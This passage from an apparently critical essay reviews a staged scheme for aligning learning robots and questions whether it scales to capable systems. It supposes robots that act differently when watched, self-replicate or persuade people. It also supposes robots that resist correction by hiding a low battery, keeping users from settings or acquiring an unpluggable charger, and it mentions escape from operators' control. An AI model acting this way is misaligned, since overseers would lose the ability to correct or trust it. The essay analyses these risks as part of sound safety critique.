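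3. Normative alignment: the robot works in the canteen under supervision, in a gradually larger area. Staff phase out behaviour that they find harmful or useless, and what remains becomes an "authorized envelope" of things that robots may learn.
4. Individual alignment: people can use the robot at home, where it can learn only within that envelope. Some robots might require a licence, as some exotic pets do, and a team could take away one that malfunctioned.

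This is sensible for a robot with modest abilities, because canteens have supervisors and most mistakes there can be fixed. The third stage also gives the robot a chance to find out what help people want, which people may not know beforehand. But the envelope is hard to define. Canteen staff wouldn't think to rule out tidying away a toddler's comfort blanket, and van Lier and colleagues don't explain how engineers would limit what a robot learns, as opposed to what it does.

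### Systems far more capable than today's robots

Van Lier and colleagues write about autonomous robots and leave systems based on language models to later work. Extending the animal analogy to those systems isn't straightforward, because it relies on the animal's body limiting what it can do. A dog can't order tools, persuade a neighbour to open the gate or copy itself. A very capable robot with internet access might do all three, so we could infer little from its gripper and wheels about the harm it could cause. Its past behaviour would also be a poorer guide if it kept learning new skills, like the simulated humanoid's jump over its maze wall.

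The order of the stages also assumes that testing is safe. Some of Claude's unintended actions on real websites happened during evaluations, which would fall in the first stage of this scheme. If a system could do irreversible harm while engineers were finding out what it can do, the later stages would come too late to prevent it.

Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. If 1,000 robots worked in canteens for a year without a serious accident, that result would be statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about three serious accidents per 1,000 robots per year, or 3,000 a year among a million robots. The calculation also assumes that the robots behave the same way at home as they do under supervision, but a robot that understood the purpose of the trial might behave differently.

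Robots that set their own goals also become harder to correct. In the daytime-visits example, the user lowers the mission's priority from 10 to 5 and the robot accepts the new number. A robot that could foresee the change would predict fewer visits afterwards, which would be a loss by its present priorities. It would then have a reason to hide its low battery or keep the user away from the settings. In their review of alignment research, Baldassarre and colleagues say that goal-directed agents may resist correction and that managing such tendencies is critical for long-term safety. But their framework has no mechanism for managing them, and it allows a robot to create new missions that serve its existing ones. Their example is learning to open doors, but a robot could also create a mission to get a spare charger that nobody can unplug.

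A more capable robot would probably understand its user's purpose better, so the translation $f$ might become the easy part. The robot would still have to adopt the purpose, and Byrnes's objections to learned values apply here as much as to LeCun's design.

The three conditions for acceptable risk are more convincing than the stages. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, and that developers shouldn't deploy a system if they can't credibly limit its remaining risk. That standard would rule out deploying a system that could escape its operators' control and prevent later revision, however useful it was. But van Lier and colleagues don't say who would oversee the stages or what laws would make developers follow them.
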